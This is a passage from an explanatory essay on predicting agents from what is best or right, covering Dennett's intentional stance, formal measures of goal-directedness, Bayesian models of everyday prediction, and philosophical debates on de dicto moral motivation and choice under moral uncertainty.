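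By this standard, Hitler's depravity explains less than Sturgeon's test suggests. It doesn't ensure that he would order a genocide, since a depraved ruler might only steal from the treasury. Hempel calls an explanation partial when it accounts for something more general than the event in question. His example is a slip by Sigmund Freud, who wrote "Thursday, October 20th" beneath a date in September. A patient was due on 20 October, and Freud thought the slip expressed a wish that she had already come. The wish might explain why he made some slip that expressed it, but many other slips would have expressed it too. Depravity might likewise explain why Hitler did something terrible, but to explain why he ordered a genocide, we need to know about his antisemitism and his power.

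The theory also allows a better case for saying that a thermostat's heater came on because the room needed heat. If the sensor is well placed and the heater works, a cold room ensures a reading below 19, whether the reading is 17, 12 or 5. The explanation relies on this connection between the need for heat and the reading, which was missing when the sensor sat on a draughty windowsill. Someone who knows about the connection can predict what the heater will do from "the room needs heat", just as Hempel needed a fact about Bismarck's dispositions to get from "the thing to do" to what Bismarck did.

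### "Slavery ended because slavery is morally wrong"

Casey Lewry and Tania Lombrozo, two psychologists at Princeton, tested whether people accept explanations of this kind. In the first study in Lewry and Lombrozo's *Ethical Explanations*, each of 220 American adults considered one of four social changes: the end of slavery, votes for women, same-sex marriage or the possible abolition of the death penalty. They rated four explanations of the change on a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (good). For slavery, the explanations were:

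- Slavery is morally wrong (the ethical explanation).
- People came to believe that owning slaves was morally wrong.
- The Northern states, which depended less on slaves economically, won the Civil War.
- Owning slaves was made illegal (the circular explanation).

Across the four changes, participants gave the ethical explanations a mean rating of 3.90 and the circular ones 2.69. They therefore gave the ethical explanations some credit, although the mean was slightly below 4, which the scale described as average. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that cited social and historical facts, such as the outcome of the Civil War.

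Lewry and Lombrozo also asked participants about their views on morality. People rated the ethical explanations more highly if they believed that humanity advances morally (a correlation of 0.15) or leaned towards moral objectivism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with a measure of objectivism that asked whether at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken, and 0.29 with another that asked whether a statement such as "slavery is morally wrong" is true, false or just an opinion. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in ratings, and the link was only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for which social change people had considered.

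Ratings showed no such correlations for the explanation that people came to believe slavery was wrong. This suggests that participants did not treat "slavery is morally wrong" just as shorthand for this explanation. Lewry and Lombrozo suggest that people who believe in moral progress and objective moral truth may treat morality as something like a causal force. But the study measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so it can't show that they cause people to accept ethical explanations.

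Sturgeon's test also can't show whether the explanations are good ones. By this test, the wrongness of slavery looks relevant. If slavery had not been wrong, it would have had to be very different, perhaps without the violence and forced labour that led people to escape, rebel and campaign against it. But slavery was just as wrong in 1765 as in 1865, so its wrongness alone can't explain why it ended in the United States when it did. The outcome of the Civil War helps explain the timing. Wrongness might still help explain why slavery always met with resistance, if it ensured that enslaved people had something to resist.

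The second study tested what people infer about someone who gives an ethical explanation. Each of 513 participants read about a character who predicted a social change. For example, James says that the death penalty will eventually become illegal. His explanation is either that it is morally wrong or that social and economic pressures will change the law. Participants then rated James's views on five-point scales. If he gave the ethical explanation, they thought him somewhat more likely to believe in moral progress (3.86 against 3.61) and moral objectivism (3.85 against 3.57).

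The explanation had a larger effect on what they thought his view of the practice itself was. The mean rating was 1.30 after an ethical explanation and 2.34 after the other kind, on a scale where 1 meant that the character definitely thought the practice was wrong. A listener can therefore learn from "because it is morally wrong" that James opposes the death penalty, even if she learns nothing about what will end it.

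## Predicting a chess program, or a person, from the best answer

Chess players agree about what counts as winning, whereas people disagree about what justice requires. An observer who can work out the best move in a position can therefore predict what a good chess program will do, even if she has never seen its code. A normative label is most likely to be useful here, because she can work out what "the right move" is before the program moves.

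### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the electricity through every component until the machine printed a move, but this would take far too long. In practice people use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

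Someone who predicts a chess program from the design stance assumes that each part will do its job. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions and work out its reply to any move. She doesn't need to know what the chips are made of, but her prediction will be wrong if one of them is faulty.

From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires. She assumes it has goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and information, such as where the pieces are. She then works out the most rational move given those goals and information, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to work out what the best move would be.

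"Rational" here means only that the design is the best one for some set of goals under some set of constraints, which in chess are the rules and the starting position. This standard doesn't refer to what the program will actually do, so predictions based on it can be wrong, unlike predictions based on a standard made to fit an algorithm's own output.

The observer also needs a reason to think the program plays well. Her assumption that it does is descriptive, like Hempel's premise that Bismarck was disposed to act rationally. She can rely on the programmers' skill to justify it, while for animals Dennett relies on natural selection. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we have never studied mice in mazes.

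Dennett didn't claim that the computer really has beliefs. An observer makes the same calculation, and therefore the same prediction, whether she talks about the computer's beliefs or its store of information.

### Where the best move stops helping

Sometimes several moves are tied for best. Suppose a program can checkmate its opponent at once with either its queen or its rook. An observer who knows only that it will make the best move can predict the checkmate, but not which piece it will use. The program might choose the first winning move on its list, and then the observer would also have to know how it orders the list.

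The observer may also be too weak a player to work out the program's best move. Chess programs now beat every human, and anyone who could always work out their best move could play as well as they do. A weaker player who assumes the program plays well can still predict that she will lose, but not how.

Flaws in the program cause a different kind of error. Suppose a program looks only three moves ahead and can capture a pawn now, but doing so will lose its queen on the fifth move. An observer who expects the best move will predict that the program leaves the pawn alone. Someone who has read the code will predict the capture and can set the trap on purpose. If the machine overheats and stops, nobody could have predicted that from either the rules of chess or the code.

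Dennett concluded that the choice of stance depends on a person's purpose. Someone playing against the computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. In the terms used earlier, "it makes the best move" can have a lot of predictive content for the opponent but little design content for the programmer, who already wants the program to do that and needs to know how to write it.

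Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what she knew or wanted, and only later question whether she is rational. This is often sensible, since someone who gives a wrong answer may not have heard the question. But an observer who always makes such revisions can explain away any failure, as Hempel's observer could with Henry's wet feet. Dennett needed a way to tell when such an explanation had become too contrived to accept.

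### How much a description saves

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one at a time always transmits a picture exactly, but it takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five black bars, describing the bars takes far fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

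The pattern can be real even if it is imperfect. Suppose a printer flips each dot with probability n. To transmit the picture exactly, the sender describes the bars and then lists the exceptions. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take on average about 900 × H(n) bits, where

H(n) = −n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)

| Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
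| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 percent noise, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description, because the picture is random. At 25 percent, it still shortens it a little. A sender who doesn't need an exact copy can leave out the exceptions and say only that there are five bars. Her description will be very short but wrong about a quarter of the dots.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on her purposes. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer if his method lets him place more bets.

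We can measure the intentional stance in the same way. Dennett says it usually lets us rule out only 90 percent of the legal moves in chess. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves 3. Without the stance, recording which move a player made takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. With it, the record takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if the player always chooses one of the 3. Over 40 such moves, the total falls from 196 bits to 63. "It plays well" is therefore informative, even though it almost never narrows the choice to a single move.

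Predicting from the best answer can save much more work when the alternative is physics. Dennett's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule based on how many of a cell's eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that someone could build a general-purpose computer inside this grid, and it could run a chess program. An observer could predict the whole pattern perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. She could instead work out White's best move in her head and learn nearly as much about what comes next, with some risk of error.

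Dennett also explains why a name is a poor description. If there are only six pictures, labeled A to F, each can be sent as a single letter. But a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long, no shorter than a list of the dots. "Right by its own standard" has the same problem when applied to the 256 thermostats. Specifying which of the 256 standards is meant takes 8 bits, as many as listing everything the thermostat does.

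The same test limits the excuses an observer can make for someone whose behaviour doesn't fit. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman called Ella fires a gun, and an interpreter insists that she didn't think it was loaded. The interpreter explains this by saying she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, then explains that mistake by some fantasy, and so on. Each excuse makes the interpretation longer, until it is no shorter than a list of what Ella did.

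Two interpreters, Jones and Brown, might still predict Ella's behaviour equally well for many years but disagree about some important act. Dennett thinks there need be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that we should use words like "want" only when they group together events that otherwise have little in common. A mouse that wants cheese may run, climb or gnaw to get it. A thermostat only closes a switch, so saying that it "wants the room to be warm" groups together very little.

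### Does McAllister meet Dennett's standard?

McAllister compared his picture of the agent that pays Omega to Dennett's intentional stance but gave up any claim that the picture helps with prediction. This is odd, because Dennett's stance is meant for predicting behavior.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts that treating one another as believers and wanters has uses besides prediction. It helps us to sympathise with people, interpret our emotions and organise our memories. But he puts prediction "at the heart of all these". R. A. Sharpe had objected that Proust's novels show us possible lives without helping us to predict anyone. Dennett replied that unpredictable people are interesting only because most of what people do is predictable.

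An observer who has filled in the details of McAllister's picture can use the intentional stance to predict when the agent will pay. The ordinary version of that stance fails here, because an observer who assumed that the agent cared only about money it could still win would expect it never to pay.

But she would make the same predictions using the equal-worlds or concern reading, because the three readings differ only in their names for the quantities in the calculation. By Dennett's standard, all three are equally good. McAllister could still prefer the "right" reading because he finds it easier to imagine, but this is a claim about his readers' imaginations, which Dennett's argument doesn't support.

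### Agents and devices

Several researchers have turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe a system from its behaviour. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a system that acts to achieve some goal, described by a utility function. They give each description a prior probability of one half and then use Bayes' rule:

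P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent description gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over all allowed goals. M_d is the corresponding average over all allowed devices.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. That gives 24 possible situations and, with four moves to choose from in each, 4²⁴ possible fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent has one of only four goals, reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Both may make mistakes at an unknown rate.

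Suppose the triangle is already moving right through empty cells and then moves right ten more times. The device description gives these ten moves a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286, wherever the balloons are. If every move was the best way to reach one particular balloon, the agent description gives them a probability of at least 1/44, which is at least 6.5 times as high. (This balloon has a 1/4 probability of being the goal, and averaging over every possible error rate gives ten correct moves out of ten a probability of 1/11.) If moving right was an error whichever balloon was the goal, the agent description gives the same ten moves a probability of only (1/11) × (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 650,000, and the device description's probability is about 2,300 times as high.

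Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle along several paths and reported how badly each description fitted. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
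| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

On the way to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The slow route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because few paths reach that balloon. For the random moves, giving each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63, which is better than either description, so calling the triangle a device there doesn't help predict its moves.

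These verdicts depend on which goals the researchers allow. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and later turned towards another. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, the agent description's score fell to 30.30, much better than the device description's.

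If every possible goal were allowed, Dewey's trick of turning a system's own behaviour into its goal would make everything look like an agent. To prevent this, "Agents and Devices" suggests giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to write down a weight of 2⁻ˡ, and weighting devices by the same rule. Suppose a device takes 100 bits to describe and the goal of copying it takes 105, since the goal has to include the device. The agent description then starts with 1/32 of the device's weight, so the trick no longer makes the system look like an agent. But "win at Go" is a shorter description than the huge list of numbers that makes up the neural network choosing AlphaGo's moves, even if that network only reacts to the board.

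If long computations also count against a description, a device is penalized for the time it takes to choose a move but an agent is not penalized for planning, so almost everything could look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the length of goals. The thermostat is borderline in any case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short.

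### How goal-directed is a mouse?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. They compare the predictions of an observer who knows the goal with random guesses.

Knowing the goal isn't enough for a prediction, because the system may pursue it well or badly. So for each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system. For a policy π, a utility function U and a single decision D, the score is

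MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ log π*(D) − log(1/N) ]

π* ranges over these "maximum entropy" policies, π*(D) is the probability that one of them gives to the act in the situation the system faces, and N is the number of available acts. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. One square contains cheese, and it is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two options,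 and one that moves at random scores 0.

The choice of goal matters here too. The next table adds a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, and shows how each mouse scores on a second possible goal, which depends only on the direction the mouse goes.

| Mouse | Goal about cheese | Goal about its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
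| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

If a goal may refer to both the cheese's position and the mouse's direction, every mouse that follows a fixed rule scores 0.69, because even "go left when the cheese is on the right" counts as a goal that some mouse achieves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the system's own acts, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

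The last mouse in the table shows that the score measures predictability, not success. A mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same score for goal-directedness towards cheese as one that always finds it. A chess program that always made the worst legal move would also score highly, although nobody would say it did the right thing. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers who dislike this result can give such behaviour a negative score.

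They also ran an experiment on a grid with a cliff along the top, in which a simulated agent tries to reach a goal square. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and found that the score of a perfect agent fell as the goal grew. When more policies succeed, an observer who learns that a policy succeeds learns less about which one it is. Similarly, "it makes the best move" is a poor prediction in a chess position where nearly every move wins.

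The score describes the system only in situations where someone has tested it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think examining a system's mechanism could have advantages over watching its behaviour, although they considered it less practical in 2024.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent pursues it optimally and the observer can see everything and redesign the agent's surroundings. It proposes judging an agent by what it internally represents as true as well as by the facts. If an agent walks to an empty square because it has mislocated the goal, its path looks aimless on the real map but sensible on the agent's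 internal map. To tell whether the agent is aimless or mistaken, a researcher has to look inside it, which gives up part of the intentional stance's main advantage.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's prior. Neither claim would have troubled Dennett, who thought that an observer chooses between patterns for practical reasons. But an observer's predictions can still fail, so a measure that depends on the observer need not be arbitrary.

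To predict a new AI system, an observer also has to know which goal to assume before she has seen much of its behaviour. A system trained to maximise a reward may not seek that reward afterwards. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

### Guessing life spans and film takings

Psychologists have also tried to predict people from the best answer. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked students to predict, for example, how long an 18-year-old man would live, or how much a film that had taken $10 million so far would earn in total. They compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner who knew the true statistics and applied Bayes' rule.

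Let t be the number in the question and T the total that the student has to guess. If someone is equally likely to come across a life or a film at any point in its course, the probability of seeing t is 1/T for any total T that is at least t. Bayes' rule then gives

p(T | t) ∝ p(T)/T, for T ≥ t

The prior p(T) comes from real data, such as the takings of 5,302 films. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median as the best answer, which is the total that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. This leads to a different rule for each kind of quantity:

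| Quantity | Shape of the prior | Best answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans | Bell curve around 75 years | Near 75 for younger men, a little above their current age for very old ones | A man of 39: about 75 |
| Film takings | Many small values and a few huge ones | Multiply by about 1.5 | $40 million so far: $60 million |
| Pharaohs' reigns | A peak followed by a long tail | Add about 6.5 years | 11 years so far: 17.5 years |

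One group of 208 undergraduates answered questions about life spans, film takings, pharaohs, poems and marriages. Another group of 142 answered questions about film lengths, the terms of US representatives, cake baking times, telephone hold times and marriages. Each student answered one question per topic, with one of five values of t chosen at random. The researchers dropped the marriage questions from the analysis because 52 percent of those asked said the marriage would last forever.

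The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal reasoner's for life spans, poems, representatives' terms and both film questions. They were also close for cakes, whose baking times follow no simple curve. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not adjust the ideal answers to fit the students' answers, so "people give the best answer" was a real prediction. It also matched the students' answers better than a rule that always doubles t, whatever the topic, by which a man of 75 would be expected to live to 150.

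For pharaohs, the students' answers were higher than predicted. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and their median answer was 30 years. An ideal reasoner who believed this would add about 12.4 years to t instead of 6.5, which closely matched the first group's answers. The students had apparently made a sensible inference from a false belief. The researchers did not invent this belief to save the theory, since they measured it separately.

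The researchers handled waiting times differently because there were no agreed statistics for them. They looked for the prior that would make the students' answers optimal. Under the best-fitting prior, someone who has been on hold for 3 minutes should expect to wait about 4 minutes in total. This prior may describe what the students believed, but it can't also be evidence that they reasoned optimally, because the researchers assumed optimal reasoning to find it.

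### Two memories or a whole distribution

The students' median answers matched the ideal ones, but no single student gave the median answer to every question. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) suggested that the accuracy came mostly from averaging over many people. They proposed that each person remembers only a few examples and does not know the whole distribution.

In Mozer, Pashler and Homaei's heuristic, MinK, a person recalls k examples and answers with the smallest one that is larger than t. Someone who is asked how long a man of 61 will live might remember one relative who died at 70 and another who died at 84, so she says 70. Someone else remembers different relatives and gives a different answer. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei found that MinK could account for the group's accuracy with just two examples per person. It also fitted the variation between people better than the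 assumption that all the students knew the true statistics and reasoned perfectly, in which case they should have given the same answer to the same question.

The two accounts describe different mechanisms that produce much the same averages, so we can't tell from the averages alone which is correct. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) looked for an experiment in which the two accounts would predict different results. The researchers used iterated learning, a method in which each answer a person gives determines the next question.

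Suppose a woman says that a man will live to 84. The experimenters pick a random age below 84, ask her how long a man of that age will live, and repeat this with her new answer. If she remembers only the deaths at 70 and 84, her answers can fall from 84 to 70 but can never rise, because every later question is about a man younger than 70. If she knew the whole distribution of life spans, her answers could go up as well as down.

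The results did not fit MinK, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a good deal about how everyday quantities are distributed. This is evidence against people relying on two fixed memories, but it doesn't show that they apply Bayes' rule step by step. A person might recall many examples, or a few new ones each time, and use some other shortcut. Assuming that people give the best answer had predicted their average answers well, but researchers had to propose and test mechanisms to choose between these possibilities.

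### What the word "optimal" added

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected more broadly to research that explains behaviour by showing that it is optimal, not by describing how the mind produces it. They compared this research to behaviourism, another attempt to explain what people do without describing mental processes. They also argued that Bayes' rule by itself explains little about the mind, because most of a model's content comes from the hypotheses and priors that its builder chooses. A builder who can choose these freely after seeing the data can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal.

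Nick Chater, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and other Bayesian researchers replied in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* (2011) that nobody held the view Jones and Love were attacking. They said that Bayesian researchers did study mental processes, compare competing models and pay close attention to the environment. The reply shows that a Bayesian can take mechanisms seriously, but it doesn't show that calling behaviour optimal describes a mechanism.

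A second exchange was about what Bayesians had claimed. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) wrote that their opponents said researchers rarely claim near-optimal performance and mostly use Bayesian models as tools. The 2006 study is an exception, since it has "optimal" in its title and its main point was the comparison with real statistics. Marcus and Davis (2013) doubted the general case for optimality, including for predictions about everyday events. They argued that researchers often choose tasks and assumptions that make people look good, and that a model can use probabilities without being rational.

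Sean Tauber and colleagues distinguish two uses of Bayesian models in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017). Some researchers use the models to set a standard for how people should reason, and claim that people meet it. Others use them only to describe how people reason, without claiming that the reasoning is good. Tauber and colleagues want researchers to say which use they intend, and show that a descriptive model can still be useful for testing psychological theories without the claim that people reason optimally.

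A descriptive model can treat students guessing the length of a pharaoh's reign as if they applied Bayes' rule to a belief that pharaohs typically reigned for 30 years. The model predicts an answer of 23.4 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11, whether or not anyone calls that answer rational. The answer may be the best one given what the students believed, though it is not the best given how long pharaohs actually reigned.

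The word "optimal" was useful in 2006 only because Griffiths and Tenenbaum tied it to real statistics. This let them choose a prior before they saw any answers, and the resulting predictions could be wrong, as they were for pharaohs. Without the claim of optimality, a researcher has to find out what people believe in some other way. She can fit the prior to their answers, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for waiting times, but then she needs new answers to test it. Or she can ask other people directly, as they did with the 35 students, whose mistaken belief about pharaohs predicted the first group's guesses better than the historical record did.

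## An agent that tries to find out what is right

The students who guessed how long a pharaoh would reign didn't have to ask what an optimal guess was, because "optimal" was the researchers' word. The agent in *UDT agents as deontologists* does care whether its act is right, but it has nothing to discover about what rightness is, because "right" means whatever maximises its fixed act-evaluating function. People are often less sure what is right. They wonder whether eating meat is wrong or how much they owe to strangers, and sometimes an argument changes their minds and then their behaviour.

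### Two ways to want what is right

"She wants to do what is right" can mean two things. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer, 1997) explains the difference with a sentence from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "I want a sloop". The speaker may want a particular boat seen in the harbour, which philosophers call a de re desire, or may want any sloop, which they call a de dicto desire. Suppose the boat in the harbour turns out to have two masts, which makes it a ketch. A buyer who wanted that particular boat still wants it, but a buyer who wanted a sloop looks elsewhere.

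Suppose a woman visits her father in hospital every evening. She may go because she wants him to have company. If that is what makes visiting right, she wants to do what is right de re, even if she has never thought about morality. Or she may go because she wants to do whatever is right and believes that visiting him is right, in which case her desire is de dicto. A nurse can't tell from the visits alone which desire she is acting on.

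### Smith's charge of fetishism

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people don't act from the de dicto desire to do what is right. He started from the observation that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. In his example, a friend convinces a man who has always supported the libertarians that his basic values are mistaken and that he should vote for the social democrats. The man then wants to vote for them.

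Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Internalists such as Smith hold that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, unless she is irrational, for instance through weakness of will. Externalists think a moral judgement motivates people only together with a separate desire. Smith asked which desire that could be. The voter's old desire to vote libertarian can't explain why he stopped wanting to, but a standing desire to do whatever is right can, because he now believes that voting for the social democrats is right.

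But Smith thought this explanation misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. Someone who cares about these things only because she wants to do right has "a fetish or moral vice". Smith borrowed an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man saves his wife rather than a stranger. If he saves her because he has concluded that it is right, he has "one thought too many". Smith concluded that externalism is false. Looking back at the book later, he lists several mistakes but remains convinced that the solution lies in some version of moral rationalism, the family of views that includes his internalism.

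Lillehammer objects that nobody in the example of the wife changes their mind, so it can't show what moves people who do. He also describes cases in which a concern for rightness looks like a strength. A woman who is tired of her husband meets somebody charming at a party. She is indifferent to her husband's feelings for the moment, but her desire to do right stops her from having an affair. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer who will be executed if the father reports him to the police. The father reports him, and Lillehammer asks why being good should require the father to want his son's death for its own sake.

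Outside morality, the de dicto desire often seems sensible. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) describes Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables are healthy for most people, but doctors advise patients on the drug warfarin to avoid those that are high in vitamin K. To make the same choices out of direct concern for what makes food healthy, Haley would need a desire to eat foods high in vitamin K if she isn't taking warfarin. Few people have desires like that, and we don't call it fetishism when the others simply want to eat what is healthy.

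Other externalists reply that a good person can have both desires. David Copp imagines Dena, who cares directly about her friends and family and then comes to want to do whatever is right. He sees no reason to think less of her. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, answers that the new desire is a fetish whatever else Dena cares about, because a fetish is an interest in something that doesn't deserve it. A man who is in love with his shoes is a shoe fetishist even if he cares about other things. The comparison doesn't settle much, because everyone agrees that shoes don't deserve love, while Copp and Zhang disagree about whether rightness deserves concern.

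More recently, philosophers have disagreed about which of the two desires makes a right act worthy of esteem. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly says that Zoë Johnson King defends the view that only the de dicto desire does, while others think that either is enough. Arpaly, who has long defended the de re desire, argues that nobody can accept both desires as grounds for esteem. If wanting to do right earns esteem, it should also excuse someone who does wrong while honestly believing it to be right, much as we excuse someone who hands over poison thinking it is vitamins. But someone who hands over vitamins thinking they are poison gets no credit. By the same reasoning, someone who does right while believing it to be wrong should get no credit, but the de re view says she can.

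In Arpaly's example, Ted thinks drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in crisis because he wants to protect her wellbeing. Whether or not Ted is admirable, an observer who relied on his opinions about right and wrong would have expected him not to buy the drink.

### What each of them does after an argument

Arpaly also offers a way to tell the two desires apart by what people do. Diana wants to do whatever is right. Deirdre wants the things that in fact make acts right, such as other people's wellbeing. Both have always refused to do a certain act. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires it. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses, even though she now believes that refusing is wrong.

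The teacher's argument has to be about morality, not ordinary facts. In one of Bosco's examples, someone decides to give to a bee charity after a volunteer explains how the loss of bees harms the environment. A donor who cared directly about the environment would give too, so the gift doesn't show which desire she has. Smith's voter is a better test case because his basic values change.

Even then, a change in behaviour doesn't prove that someone has a de dicto desire. Bosco explains that James Dreier has described a person who acquires a new, direct desire for whatever she comes to believe is right. Her behaviour would look the same as Diana's. Dreier preferred another model, which *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* also discusses, in which a good person wants to *want* to do what is right, and this desire produces direct desires for particular acts. The test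 can detect that a person's judgements about rightness control her behaviour, but not in which of these ways.

### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Diana's teacher convinced her completely, but most arguments leave people only partly convinced. One proposal for choosing in that condition is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it:

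EC(a) = Σᵢ p(Vᵢ) · CWᵢ(a)

Here p(Vᵢ) is the probability the agent gives to moral view Vᵢ, and CWᵢ(a) is that view's score for act a. The formula resembles the updating agent's, with moral views in place of possible worlds. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that people should follow the formula whenever possible.

Suppose an agent has promised to help a friend move house but could spend the day helping flood victims instead. Act A is breaking the promise and act B is keeping it. View 1 holds that only wellbeing matters, and view 2 holds that promises matter a great deal.

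| | Probability | Score of A (break) | Score of B (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0.4 | −20 | 5 |

Breaking the promise has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and keeping it has an expected score of 0.4 × 5 = 2. The agent keeps the promise, although it thinks view 1 is more likely to be correct. Somebody then gives the agent an argument that raises the probability it assigns to view 1 to 0.9. Breaking the promise now has an expected score of 9 − 2 = 7 and keeping it has 0.5, so the agent breaks the promise.

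If p is the probability of view 1, breaking scores 30p − 20 and keeping scores 5 − 5p, so the agent switches from keeping to breaking when p passes 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, an argument that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 must be six times as likely to survive scrutiny if view 1 is correct as if view 2 is. Starting from 0.6, an argument 1.7 times as likely would be just enough to change the agent's choice.

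Another agent has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that its builder wrote permanently into its act-evaluating function. It also keeps the promise at first, but the same argument leaves its scores at −2 and 2.

| Agent | Before the argument | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected choiceworthiness | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Fixed function with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
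| Cares only about keeping promises | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Acts on whichever view it finds most probable | Breaks it | Breaks it |

As Wei Dai objected to McAllister, "it maximises its built-in function" could describe any agent, so an observer can't tell from it whether a moral argument will have any effect on the agent. The description "it is trying to do what is right, and isn't sure what that is" gives her a reason to expect that the argument will have an effect.

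It doesn't let her predict how large the effect will be. The agent in the last row is also trying to do right, but it follows a rule that MacAskill and Ord reject, which they call My Favorite Theory. It would start keeping its promise only if an argument brought view 1 below 50 percent. Confidence can also be more or less stable. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) reviews a paper in which Smith distinguishes the certitude, importance and robustness of an evaluative judgement. In the example, the probabilities represent certitude and the scores represent importance. Robustness is how well someone's confidence survives new information. A person who has thought about promises for twenty years and one who has read a single essay might both put view 1 at 60 percent. They would act alike now, but a new argument might change only the essay reader's confidence.

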